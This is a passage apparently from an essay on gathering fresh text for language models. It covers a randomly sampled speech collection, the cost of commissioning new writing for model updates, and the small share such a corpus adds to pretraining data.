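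If the organisers chose the 10,000 people at random, the collection would also be a fair sample of the population, which neither the old web nor the new one provides. Researchers could repeat it every year to find new words, estimate how often people use common ones, and learn why opinions are changing. Developers could also use it to test old models on current material. The collection would be too small to measure precisely how often people use rare words. Speech is also a poor guide to how people write, so some of the budget should go to supervised writing.

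Updating specific knowledge takes little text too. A few thousand licensed guidelines, software manuals and news reports can support retrieval, and paid experts can write examples of new tasks. A general update of the model's weights takes far more text. Even 20 billion tokens, the low estimate for recent human English in a single crawl, would cost $600 million to commission on the middle terms. Filtered web pages and forum licences are much cheaper, though less certain.

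A small collection adds very little to the bulk of pretraining. Even if repeated without limit, 100 million tokens would be worth less than 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token reserve.
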